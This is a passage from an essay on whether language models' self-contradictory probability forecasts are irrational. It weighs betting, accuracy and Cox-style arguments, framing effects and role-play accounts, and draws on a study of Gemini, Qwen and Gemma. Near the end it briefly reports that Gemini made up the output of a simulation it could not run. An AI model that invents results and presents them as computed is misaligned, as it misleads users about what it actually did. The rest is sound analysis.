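One of these is positive whenever the other is negative, and both are zero when *s* equals *t*, so no choice of *s* and *t* makes the agent lose in both cases.

The theorem sets a low bar, since an agent can, as Andrews points out, satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

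### An agent can refuse to bet

One objection is that nobody has to take these bets. Gemini has no money, and it was asked for a probability, not a price. A human bookmaker who posted both prices by mistake would withdraw them as soon as a customer tried to exploit them.

An agent who refuses the bets avoids losing money but still holds the two different numbers. Ramsey already considered the fault more basic than the loss. He wrote that anyone who violated the laws of probability would make choices that depended on the exact form of the options, and he called this absurd. Brian Skyrms, in *Pragmatics and Empiricism* (1984), and Brad Armendt, in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (1993), developed this into a reply. On their reading, the bets only show that the agent evaluates the same thing in two ways, which Armendt calls a divided mind.

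The India–Pakistan pair fits this description exactly because it is one contract with two prices. In the Taiwan case, the two contracts together are certain to pay $1. The agent values them at a total of $1.23, even though it values $1 in cash at $1.

Another well-known objection to that last step is that fair prices for single bets need not be fair for a package. A person may think $30 is a fair price for each of two concert tickets, yet refuse to pay $60 for both because the concerts are on the same night. Similarly, an agent could accept either Taiwan contract at its stated price but reject the pair. Requiring the package price to equal the sum of the two prices seems close to assuming the addition rule that the argument is meant to prove.

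For a claim and its complement, however, the argument can do without packages. Compare two single bets:

- The agent buys the contract on no blockade for $0.88. It gains $0.12 if there is no blockade and loses $0.88 if there is one.
- The agent sells the contract on a blockade for $0.12. It keeps the $0.12 if there is no blockade. If there is one, it pays out $1, so it loses $0.88.

The purchase and the sale are the same bet described in two ways, because the agent gains and loses the same amounts in the same circumstances. But at Gemini's stated probabilities, the purchase is fair and the sale is a bad deal, because a fair price for the blockade contract is $0.35. Gemini's probabilities therefore imply two different evaluations of a single bet, even before anyone adds up prices.

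The package objection is stronger when there are three or more possibilities. For example, the commercial system Jev gave three exclusive labels probabilities that added up to 1.14, and turning that into a sure loss requires buying several contracts together. But the contradictions that matter most here, between paraphrases and between a claim and its negation, don't depend on combining contracts in this way.

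Another response is to reject the assumption that an agent buys and sells at the same price. In theories of imprecise probability, an agent has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price, and may decline any trade in between. If 0.35 and 0.88 were both lowest selling prices, they would be compatible. Selling the no-blockade contract for $0.88 is the same bet as buying the blockade contract for $0.12, so the two forecasts would describe a range of 12% to 35% for a blockade. If they were both highest buying prices, the sure loss of $0.23 would remain. Nothing in the prompt suggests either reading, since it was a request for one number that represents the probability. Even an agent with a range of probabilities should give the same range to both descriptions of the India–Pakistan event.

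In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced his earlier psychological reading of subjective probability with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by how probable they are. This change makes the argument easier to apply to language models, because it doesn't require a model to feel confident about anything. But the argument then applies most directly when someone uses a model's probabilities to choose actions. For example, a company that bought insurance whenever the price fell below the model's forecast would overpay in the way shown in the table.

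### Incoherent forecasts are less accurate than they could be

Many philosophers think that even a sound betting argument gives the wrong kind of reason for having coherent credences. It shows that incoherent credences are bad for the agent's finances, but not why they are bad as beliefs. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, James Joyce (1998) argued from accuracy instead, extending de Finetti's result for squared error.

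Squared error is the Brier loss described earlier. The first row below shows the total for the two Taiwan forecasts. The second shows the total for the coherent pair from before, made by subtracting half of the 0.23 excess from each forecast.

| Probability of a blockade and of none | Total error if there is a blockade | Total error if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 0.88 | 1.197 | 0.137 |
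| 0.235 and 0.765 | 1.170 | 0.110 |

The coherent pair has lower error than the model's own forecasts whatever happens, so it was the better choice even before anyone knew the outcome. Philosophers say that the coherent pair dominates the model's forecasts.

A geometric argument shows why this always works. Each pair of forecasts is a point on a plane, with the probability of a blockade on one axis and the probability of no blockade on the other. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The ends of the line are the two possible outcomes, and the total squared error is the squared distance to the end that matches the actual outcome. By Pythagoras' theorem, moving an incoherent point to the nearest point on the line reduces the squared distance to both ends by the square of the distance moved. For the Taiwan pair, this reduction is 0.23² / 2, or about 0.026.

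A coherent pair, by contrast, cannot be dominated. Moving it along the line brings it closer to one end but farther from the other, and moving it off the line adds to the distance. The same reasoning applies to paraphrases, but the coherent line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) because both wordings must be true or false together. Replacing 0.03 and 0.10 with 0.065 for each lowers the total error by about 0.002, whether the wordings are true or false. This improvement is tiny, so although domination shows that an agent could do better, it doesn't show that the mistake is large.

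The argument also doesn't identify the right forecast. Any probability of a blockade from about 0.227 to 0.261, paired with its complement, has a lower error than Gemini's pair whether or not the blockade happens. A probability of 0.12 does not, because its error would be higher if the blockade happened. Yet 0.12 could still be the best forecast given the evidence, if the 88% was well founded and the 35% was not. An agent that learns it is incoherent knows it should change something, but it has to go back to the evidence to find out what.

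The main dispute is over how to measure error. When error is measured by the plain difference instead of the squared difference, Gemini's pair has a total error of 1.53 if there is a blockade and 0.47 if there is none. The coherent pair has the same totals, so it no longer has an advantage. Defenders of the argument reply that the plain difference is a poor measure because it rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Her expected error is 0.42 if she reports 0.7 but only 0.3 if she reports 1. With squared error, she minimises her expected error by reporting 0.7. Joel Predd and colleagues (2009), in *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules*, proved that incoherent forecasts are dominated under every continuous measure that rewards honest reporting in this way. The accuracy argument is therefore about as strong as the case for using such a measure, which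 most statisticians accept for other reasons.

### Every route should lead to the same conclusion

The physicist Richard Cox (1946), in *Probability, Frequency and Reasonable Expectation*, derived the rules of probability without arguing from bets or errors. E. T. Jaynes, also a physicist, built his textbook *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003) on Cox's approach. Jaynes imagined designing a robot that reasons about uncertain claims. One of his rules was that if the robot can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way must give the same result.

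Cox started with numbers that express how plausible a claim is, without assuming that they obey the probability axioms. He assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on how plausible B is and how plausible A is once B is given. Call the function that combines these two numbers F. With three claims, a reasoner can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. The results agree only if

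F(F(*x*, *y*), *z*) = F(*x*, F(*y*, *z*)).

Given some conditions of smoothness, this equation forces F to be multiplication, once the plausibilities are on a suitable scale. Cox then assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A. Negating a claim twice must return its original plausibility, and the results must also fit the multiplication rule. Writing *w* for plausibility on the new scale, the only solutions have the form

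*w*(A)^*m* + *w*(not A)^*m* = 1,

where *m* is some positive number. If one defines the probability of A as *w*(A)^*m*, the ordinary rule for complements follows.

No choice of *m* gives a scale on which all of Gemini's answers are coherent. The Taiwan pair fits the equation if *m* is about 1.6. But the same model gave 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to someone who is not a Democrat winning it, and this pair fits only if *m* is about 1.08. No scale makes the India–Pakistan pair coherent, because there a single claim has two values.

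Cox's argument also has weaknesses. Joseph Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999) describes a finite set of claims whose plausibilities satisfy Cox's conditions but cannot be rescaled into probabilities. Ruling out such cases takes a further assumption about how many different claims and plausibilities there are. Cox also assumed that one number is enough to express plausibility, which a defender of imprecise probability would deny.

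Cox and Jaynes also assume that paraphrases are equally plausible, which a critic might want them to prove. For Jaynes, the most basic axiom of plausible reasoning is that two claims are equally plausible if each is true exactly when the other is. Someone who thinks that wording may affect rational credence would reject this axiom. The betting and accuracy arguments are stronger against such a critic because they identify a disadvantage of giving equivalent claims different credences.

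### What follows for language models

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, applied this tradition to language models in a manuscript titled *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024). Filbry and colleagues summarise his claim as being that probabilities sampled from a model in the form of words rule out ideal rationality. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model predicts text, so its answers reflect how probable each possible next word is.
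2. How likely a description is to come next is a different matter from how likely the event is, or how valuable the action is, that it describes.
3. A system that answers in this way is bound to make incoherent forecasts. Its choices are bound to be intransitive, which means that it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
4. Incoherent forecasts permit a Dutch book. Intransitive choices permit a money pump, in which the system pays a little for each swap around the circle and ends up with what it had at the start.
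5. An ideally rational agent is open to neither.

Goldstein concludes that the architecture of language models limits them in principle. The first two premises describe how the models work, and the fifth rests on the arguments above, so most of the doubt concerns the third.

That premise is true in one sense. At a temperature above zero, every token normally has some chance of being picked, so a model that usually answers 0.235 to the blockade question will occasionally answer something else. Over enough questions, it will contradict itself, even if its most probable answers are coherent. If ideal rationality allows no exceptions, such a model is not ideally rational. But we learn little about any actual model from this, because one contradiction in a billion answers would be enough to disqualify it.

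If the software always takes the most probable token, the premise is much harder to defend. A network could have 0.235 as its most probable answer when the question is about a blockade and 0.765 when it is about no blockade, with similarly matching answers to every other question in some finite list. This network predicts text like any other language model, and its stated forecasts are coherent. Predicting text allows the answers to match but doesn't guarantee it. The first two premises explain why coherence isn't automatic, which is a weaker conclusion than Goldstein's.

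The evidence on choices is also mixed. Andrews describes an experiment in which Yiting Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a series of budgets and asked it to divide the money between two goods. They scored how closely its choices fit a single consistent set of preferences, with 1 as the best possible score. The model averaged above 0.997 in each of four areas, including risk and food, and did better than human subjects. This is evidence against the idea that choices made by predicting text must be badly inconsistent. Andrews cautions that the test used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and that a test with more of both might find more violations. He also cites Wen (2025), who found that assigning a model the role of a specialist, such as an economist, made its choices substantially less consistent.

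For probabilities, Andrews recommends testing coherence within one fixed role, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in different roles, such as a weather forecaster and a character in a story, should agree. The Taiwan forecasts meet this condition because the model had the same role both times and only the question changed.

De Finetti's theorem establishes that no single probability function fits both of Gemini's answers, but not that Gemini has no credences. The model could have defective credences, as people are usually thought to. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports an experiment in which people chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options described how many people would be saved, 72% chose the certain outcome over the gamble. When the same options described how many would die,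 only 22% did. Few would conclude from this that these people had no beliefs or preferences about the disease.

Someone who holds the strong version of the view can argue that people differ from language models, because a person's beliefs show not only in her answer to one question but also in what she does, what she remembers and what she corrects when she notices a conflict. Filbry and colleagues observe that a language model is connected to the events it forecasts only through language. If its numbers change with how an event is described, and nothing else about the model identifies one of them as its real estimate, there may be no fact about how likely it thinks a blockade is. Whether anything else does so is an empirical question that the laws of probability cannot answer.

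## The argument that the requirement is too strong or does not apply

One can accept the mathematics and still deny that inconsistent answers make a language model irrational. Perhaps no finite reasoner could fully obey the laws of probability. The wording of a question may also carry relevant information, so that two wordings justify different answers. Finally, a system built to continue text may have no more reason to be consistent than a novelist has to make her characters agree.

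### No finite reasoner recognises every equivalence

The laws of probability require an agent to give equivalent claims the same credence, even when the equivalence is very hard to spot. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how strong this requirement is with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any other claim, including 1 + 1 = 2. A conclusion can't be less probable than a claim that entails it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of this digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, similar reasoning requires a credence of 0. A coherent agent therefore can't give it 10%, although that is the sensible answer for anyone who hasn't computed the digit.

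Philosophers call an agent that is certain of every logical truth logically omniscient. By 1950, the statistician I. J. Good had noticed that probability theory requires logical omniscience, and others have since proposed weaker requirements.

A Dutch book is normally a set of bets that loses money in every logically possible circumstance. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking proposes counting only the circumstances that the agent doesn't know to be impossible, and he doesn't assume that someone who knows a premise also knows everything that follows from it. A person who hasn't calculated a given decimal digit may therefore treat all ten values as possible and give each a credence of 10%. She has to give two claims the same credence only if she knows that they are equivalent.

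Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), objected that coherence of this kind has too little mathematical structure. His own solution came from a puzzle about science. In 1915 Einstein became more confident in his new theory of gravity when he found that it explained a slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Evidence that is already certain has a probability of 1, with or without the theory, so Bayes' rule leaves the theory's probability unchanged. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned that his theory entails the shift, a logical fact that a logically omniscient agent would have known from the start.

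Garber lets the agent treat "the theory entails the shift" as a single unanalysed sentence that could be true or false. The table applies his abstract numerical example to Einstein. The shift itself has a probability of 1 throughout.

| | The theory entails the shift | The theory does not entail it |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The theory is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent's credence in the theory starts at 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the agent discovers the entailment, it conditions on the first column, and its credence in the theory rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The agent obeys the axioms at every step, even though it starts out unsure of a logical truth. Garber compares this kind of Bayesianism to a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter for a given problem.

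Haim Gaifman (2004), in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, also works with a limited set of sentences. He asks that an agent's probabilities be consistent with the deductions available within that set, and he stresses that people's probabilities change with the context.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead imagine a market in which every mathematical sentence is a stock. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's credence that day. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

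Logical induction relaxes the ban on Dutch books, because the reasoner only has to avoid being exploited by traders with limited computing power. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the reasoner learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a logical inductor can recognise a pattern in the theorems it receives before anyone proves that pattern. However, their algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

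### Plain negation is easy to recognise

These proposals do little to excuse a model that gives a blockade of Taiwan 35% and no blockade 88%. Garber's agent may doubt whether a theory entails an observation, but it must be certain of every truth-functional tautology, which is a sentence that is true whatever the facts because of how it uses "and", "or" and "not". "There will be a blockade or there will not" is such a sentence, so the two credences must sum to 1. Hacking's version requires the same of any agent that knows what "not" means.

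Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one claim is that a program will output 0 and another is that it will output 1. A good reasoner that sees that both can't be true should give them credences that total at most 1, even before it can run the program. A trader needs hardly any computation to profit from a mistake about a claim and its negation, since it only has to check whether the two prices total $1.

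Taken literally, though, the market criterion allows any finite list of mistakes, since it only rules out unlimited profits. It also describes a reasoner that revises its prices every day, whereas a chatbot's network usually stays the same between chats. Reasoning mode, the closest thing a language model has to extra time, helped GPT-5.4 with stacked negations but made it worse at questions about "all" and "some". This suggests that too little computation isn't the only cause of contradictions.

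Garber's framework is somewhat more permissive about paraphrases. In it, "at least 1,000 people will die" and "the death toll will reach four figures" could count as unrelated sentences, because no "not" or "and" links them. An agent that was unsure whether they were equivalent could coherently give them credences of 3% and 10%. The same applies to the comparison of the river and the salt flat. But an agent that is certain of the equivalence, as Gemini presumably is, must give both sentences the same credence.

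A defender could reply that it's possible to know two questions are equivalent without thinking of one when answering the other. If the questions are asked in separate chats, the model can't compare its answers, and no reasoner could check an answer against every question someone might ask. But plain negation doesn't require a comparison, because a forecaster can drop the "not", estimate the probability of the remaining claim and subtract it from 1. As long as her estimate of that claim is stable, her two answers will be coherent even if she has forgotten the first when she gives the second.

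### What the wording of a question reveals

A defender can also argue that Bayesian rationality may require different answers. A Bayesian conditions on everything she learns, including that someone asked her a question in particular words. A passenger who hears "Is this train not stopping at Leeds?" may suspect that the speaker has seen or heard something suggesting that it isn't.

Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson found in *What a Speaker's Choice of Frame Reveals* (2003) that people were more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it had previously been full, and "half full" if it had previously been empty. Both descriptions give the same amount of water, but a listener can learn something about the glass's history from the speaker's choice. Shlomi Sher and McKenzie argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) that logically equivalent descriptions can carry different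 information, in which case it may be rational to respond to them differently.

For forecasts, one can work out exactly how much the wording has to reveal. Let *p* be an agent's credence in a blockade after someone asks whether there will be one, and *q* its credence in a blockade after someone asks whether there will not. If the agent is coherent within each conversation, it answers *p* to the first question and 1 − *q* to the second. The complement sum is then

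*p* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + (*p* − *q*).

The excess over 1 is the difference the wording makes to the credence in a blockade. The axioms alone allow any difference, as Imel and Qi grant.

The difference between the answers still has to be a reasonable response to the evidence in the wording. Gemini's forecasts of 35% and 88% would mean that its credence in a blockade was 35% after the plain question and 12% after the negated one. The odds are about 0.54 and 0.14, which differ by a factor of about four. If people used the two wordings equally often when no blockade was coming, they would have to use the plain one four times as often as the negated one when a blockade was coming for Gemini's answers to be right. Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot about Taiwan could know enough for that to be true.

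A smaller gap is easier to defend. If the factor were 1.2 instead of four, a credence of 30% after the negated question would correspond to about 34% after the plain one, and the complement sum would be 1.04. But even 1.2 may be too high, because both wordings mention a blockade. Someone who asks either question probably thinks a blockade is worth asking about, so this part of the evidence is the same in both conversations. The gap between the India–Pakistan wordings is even harder to defend, because "reach four figures" would have to be stronger evidence of a deadly conflict than "at least 1,000" by a factor of about 3.6.

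If a question's wording is evidence about the claim, then asking about a claim must be evidence for it when the model's probabilities for the claim and its negation sum to more than 1, and evidence against it when they sum to less. But Qwen's sums were too high when it wrote numbers and too low when Li and colleagues used the probabilities of its "Yes" tokens. A defender would also have to explain why asking for a number instead of a yes or no reverses that evidence.

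An experimenter could test this defence by telling the model that a coin toss decided which wording it would see. The wording would then carry no information about the event, so a Bayesian's two answers would sum to 1. If the sum of the model's two answers were still as far from 1 as before, the model would not be treating the wording as evidence in the way the defence supposes.

### People are inconsistent too

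If people can't meet the requirement either, it may be too strong. The standard example is Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment, in which people's choices changed when the options described deaths instead of lives saved. But some of this effect may come from how people interpret the sentences. *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (Mandel, 2014) found that most people read the numbers in such problems as minimums. In a group of 600, "at least 200 people will be saved" is not equivalent to "at least 400 people will die." When Mandel made clear that the numbers were exact, the effect disappeared.

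Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) went further in *Support Theory*, which drops extensionality altogether as a description of human judgment. In their theory, probabilities attach to descriptions of events. Each description A has some support, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

A detailed description can have more support than a general description of the same event, because the details remind people of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. In one experiment, people on average gave a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes, but their average probabilities for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

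Even so, support theory keeps the rule for complements. If B is the negation of A, their judged probabilities are s(A) and s(B), each divided by s(A) + s(B), so they sum to 1. Tversky and Koehler cite a study by Thomas Wallsten, David Budescu and Rami Zwick (1993) in which people judged 300 statements about history and geography, with each statement and its complement on different days. The average complement sum was 1.02, though errors in opposite directions could cancel out in that average. Later, in *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment* (1999), Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found sums below 1 on difficult questions about which people knew little. Still, this is the rule that people seem to follow best, and Gemini broke it by 23 points.

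This also limits what we can conclude from the resemblance Zhu and Griffiths found between human and machine errors. They asked four older models, including GPT-4, about pairs of events and their combinations. One of their tests uses the fact that the probability of A plus the probability of "B and not A" should equal the probability of "A or B". For both people and models, the first two probabilities tended to add up to more than the third.

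Zhu and Griffiths explain this by supposing that each answer starts from a coherent probability but moves some way toward 0.5. For example, an agent might multiply every probability by 0.8 and add 0.1:

| Claim | Underlying probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| B and not A | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| not A | 0.7 | 0.66 |

The first two stated probabilities add up to 0.60 when they should add up to 0.50. But the stated probabilities of A and "not A" still sum to 1, because the pull toward the middle raises one by as much as it lowers the other. This human-like bias therefore can't make them sum to 1.23.

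A closer human parallel is the tendency of people in surveys to agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads out. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser (1981) report that about 60% of one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime in the United States. In a comparable group, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame. If the two groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with both statements. Survey researchers treat this as a measurement error and try to write questions that avoid it. Nobody takes the error as a reason to think that both statements could be true, though it may be common and forgivable.

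### Whether the norm applies to a text predictor

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) questions the assumption, made in the defence so far, that a language model is the kind of thing that ought to be coherent. It distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her. No such standard applies to a toaster, so it is arational.

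Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model is more like the person or the toaster depends on what its internal states are for. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, but someone who works in an office makes no mistake by imagining that she is head chef at a French restaurant. When developers train a network only to continue text, its internal states serve their purpose if they help to predict the next token. The network may contain a detailed representation of the world, but a simpler and less accurate one would serve that purpose equally well if it predicted the text just as well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that these states aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world.

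The training text is also full of contradictions. Suppose people on internet forums answer yes 60% of the time when asked whether coffee is good for the heart, and also 60% of the time when asked whether it is not good for the heart. A network that predicts these answers accurately will give "yes" a probability of 0.6 in both cases, so the complement sum will be 1.2. If it gave 0.6 and 0.4, it would be coherent but would predict the second set of answers less well. A person learns from a world that contains no contradictions, even when her evidence about it conflicts. Hofweber and colleagues think this is why it is reasonable to demand coherence of people but not of a network that only learns to predict text.

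They also see a difficulty in ascribing credences to a model at all, since a network gives probabilities to tokens and not to propositions. They propose to connect the two through the question "Is it the case that *p*?" Let as(*p*) be the total probability of all replies that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", and ds(*p*) the total for all replies that disagree. The model's credence in *p* is then

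cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

If a model gives a probability of 0.48 to agreeing with *p*, 0.12 to disagreeing and 0.40 to avoiding the question, its credence in *p* is calculated by ignoring the avoided answers, which gives 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.8. Reading only the probabilities of the "Yes" and "No" tokens, as Li and colleagues did with Qwen, is a practical approximation. Replies such as "I am quite sure that *p*" don't count towards the credence, because how sure a model sounds ought to match its credence and so shouldn't help define it.

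This definition doesn't require the credences in *p* and "not *p*" to sum to 1. If they don't, Hofweber and colleagues consider the model less rational, but they don't take this to show that it lacks credences. On their account, Qwen has credences, many of them incoherent, which contradicts the strong version of the first view.

Hofweber and colleagues need a better defence of using token probabilities to measure belief. They argue that a stronger belief should make "yes" more likely, but it should also make a model write a higher number, and for Qwen the two measures disagreed badly. They acknowledge that their definition would not work for a model that lies. It also fits reasoning models poorly, since these produce a long text before they answer yes or no.

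### The models that ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues exempt only models whose training has no connection to truth. Developers usually train chat assistants further with human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters rate truthful answers highly, truth becomes one of the aims of the model's internal states. Hofweber and colleagues think a model could also acquire this aim through a camera that connects it to its surroundings, or through training on text its developers selected for being true. For all such models they accept Joyce's argument from accuracy, which implies that the models' credences ought to obey the axioms.

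The exemption therefore covers few of the contradictions that matter to users, because almost everyone uses models that developers have trained to be helpful and accurate. One could object that human raters reward answers they believe, which may be false. Hofweber and colleagues mention this worry but do not resolve it. If it exempted assistants from the norm, it would also exempt people, who learn much of what they know from teachers who can be wrong.

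Their account does make contradictions harder to interpret. An assistant first learns to predict text that contains contradictions, and then learns to be truthful. When it contradicts itself, it may be failing to be truthful or reproducing the kind of contradictions it learned to predict. To tell which, a researcher would have to control how contradictory the training text is, and nobody can do this for the text that companies use. Even for statements built only from "and", "or" and "not", no known method always decides quickly whether a large set of them can all be true together.

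In a companion study, *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of contradiction. According to Hofweber and colleagues, the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. They take this as largely supporting the idea that rational norms influence models. But a network that only copied the frequencies in its training text would show the same pattern, so the result fits that explanation at least as well.

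Hofweber and colleagues also deny that Bayes' rule is a norm for language models yet, because they think it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive anything. Anyone who agrees with them can't also excuse Gemini's forecasts by saying the wording was evidence, because that defence assumes a model can have evidence.

Users can demand consistent forecasts from a language model whether or not it has beliefs. A kitchen scale has no beliefs, but if it gives two weights for the same bag of flour, at least one is wrong, and inconsistent forecasts have the same problem. And if an arational model is exempt from the norm because it has no beliefs, then its numbers aren't credences, which is the strong version of the first view.

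### One network, many characters

The last defence is that even if a model's answers express beliefs, those beliefs do not all belong to the same believer. A network learns from text by millions of writers and can continue it in any of their voices. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, therefore suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing characters. In their example, a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, asking it to think of an object. After some yes/no questions the user gives up, and the chatbot names an object. If the user regenerates this last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, because it never settled on one at the start.

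The two Taiwan questions might likewise bring out two characters who disagree. Nobody contradicts himself when one analyst expects a blockade and another doesn't.

Disagreement between characters can't produce the gap on its own. Suppose one character gives a blockade 60% and another gives it 10%, and both are coherent. If the network weights them equally, its average forecast is 35% for a blockade and 65% for no blockade, which sum to 100%. Any average of coherent forecasts is coherent as long as the weights stay the same. The average would reach Gemini's 88% for no blockade only if the first character's weight fell from 50% to 4% when the question contains a "not". The defence therefore needs a reason why a negation would change the weights that much.

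If the model instead picked one character at random for each answer, repeating the same question should produce some forecasts near 60% and others near 10%. That pattern would support the defence, while forecasts clustered around 35% would count against it.

Subramaniam's finding that different instructions led to more contradictions offers some support, since different instructions may bring out different characters. But the models also contradicted themselves under the same instructions, and Gemini had the role of expert forecaster for both Taiwan questions. If "expert forecaster" still covers many characters with different opinions, a user has no practical way to question the same character twice.

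Companies also offer their customers a single assistant with one name. If two clerks at a bank quote different balances for the same account, the bank can't excuse the discrepancy by saying that each clerk was consistent. The customer wants to know how much money is in the account, just as someone who asks Gemini about a blockade of Taiwan wants to know how likely it is.

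## The argument that a coherent view lies behind the answers

The first two views judge a model by its answers to separate questions. On the third view, these answers are poor evidence of what the model thinks. A model that gets each question in a new chat has no access to its other answers, so it can't resolve a conflict between them the way a person can when she notices that two of her forecasts disagree.

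The view combines two claims. The first is that a model can make its answers coherent when it sees how the questions are related. The second is that the model already has a credence in an event such as a blockade of Taiwan before anyone asks, and that asking the questions separately fails to reveal it. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

### The same questions in one chat

The best evidence comes from the study that produced the Taiwan forecasts. Filbry and colleagues took questions about future events from ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, and built ten scenarios for each of three tests. One test pairs an event with its complement and another pairs two paraphrases. The third uses six nested events, such as Russia controlling at least 70%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% of Donbas at the end of October 2026. Russia can't control 75% of the region without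 controlling 70% of it, so the probability must not rise with the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke all three rules when it answered in separate chats:

| Test | First question | Second question | Answers | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | Someone who is not a Democrat wins it | 50%, 55% | must sum to 100% |
| Nested events | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas | Russia controls at least 75% of Donbas | 60%, 80% | second can't exceed first |
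| Paraphrase | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan | The death toll reaches four figures | 3%, 10% | must be equal |

The other two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B, erred in the opposite direction on the paraphrase. Both gave 20% to at least 1,000 deaths and 10% to a toll in four figures. This makes it less likely that a good forecaster would pick up a hint of a deadlier conflict from the words "four figures".

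Each model answered the questions in separate chats and then in a single chat, where it could see the earlier questions and its answers. In separate chats, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and test. In a single chat, that share fell sharply for all three models on all three tests. Gemini's fell to 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in one of 30 scenarios.

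Filbry and colleagues infer that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability. They attribute the contradictions between chats to "the absence of a persistent common representation". This explanation supports their inference, but it counts against the claim that a stored credence lies behind the answers.

The results on updating also concern ability. The models had to identify an animal in a game of 20 questions and classify fictional proteins from simulated laboratory measurements, giving new probabilities after each piece of evidence. Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian player's. Reasoning mode closed most of this gap. In one protein problem, the correct probabilities for the two leading candidates were 96.7% and 3.3%. Gemma answered 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, but got both numbers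 exactly right with it. On a harder version that has no exact solution, Gemini made up the output of a simulation it couldn't run, but came close to the right answer once it could execute code. The protein problems supply the prior and everything else the calculation needs, so a model can succeed without having any view of its own.

### How much the study can show

Each test has only ten scenarios, so one scenario changes a rate by ten percentage points. If Gemini's 10% represents three violations in 30, its true rate could be from about 2% to 27%. The drop from more than half is still too large to be due to chance.

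How Filbry and colleagues count violations matters more. They count any deviation, however small, because a gambler can turn a small gap into a large loss by raising the stakes. But random sampling alone can produce small gaps. Suppose a forecaster has perfectly coherent credences but is equally likely to state each one correctly, five points too high or five points too low. She would fail the complement test two times in three, because her two errors cancel out in only three of the nine possible combinations. She would fail the paraphrase test equally often, and the test of six nested credences 48% of the time if those credences were five points apart.

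A model with a coherent view and slightly noisy answers might therefore show violation rates of around 50% in separate chats. This supports the third view only where the gaps are small. Errors of five points can't explain why Gemini's forecast for Donbas rose by 20 points when it should have stayed the same or fallen. To find out how much of a gap is noise, a researcher would need to ask each question many times in separate chats and compare the averages.

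Some of the pairs are also faulty. In one supposed complement pair, the questions are whether Tesla will remove Elon Musk as chief executive before 2027 and whether he will still hold the post on January 1, 2027. He could also resign, which would make both answers no, so a careful forecaster's probabilities should sum to less than 1. The paraphrase pair about courts that "block" or "strike down" ballot restrictions has a similar flaw.

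Pairs like these can inflate the violation rate in separate chats and reward a mistake in a single chat. A model that subtracts its first answer about Musk from 1 passes, while one that allows for a resignation fails. Gemma failed only one of 30 scenarios, so it must have answered at least one of these two pairs as if the pair were exact.

### A prior view or a subtraction

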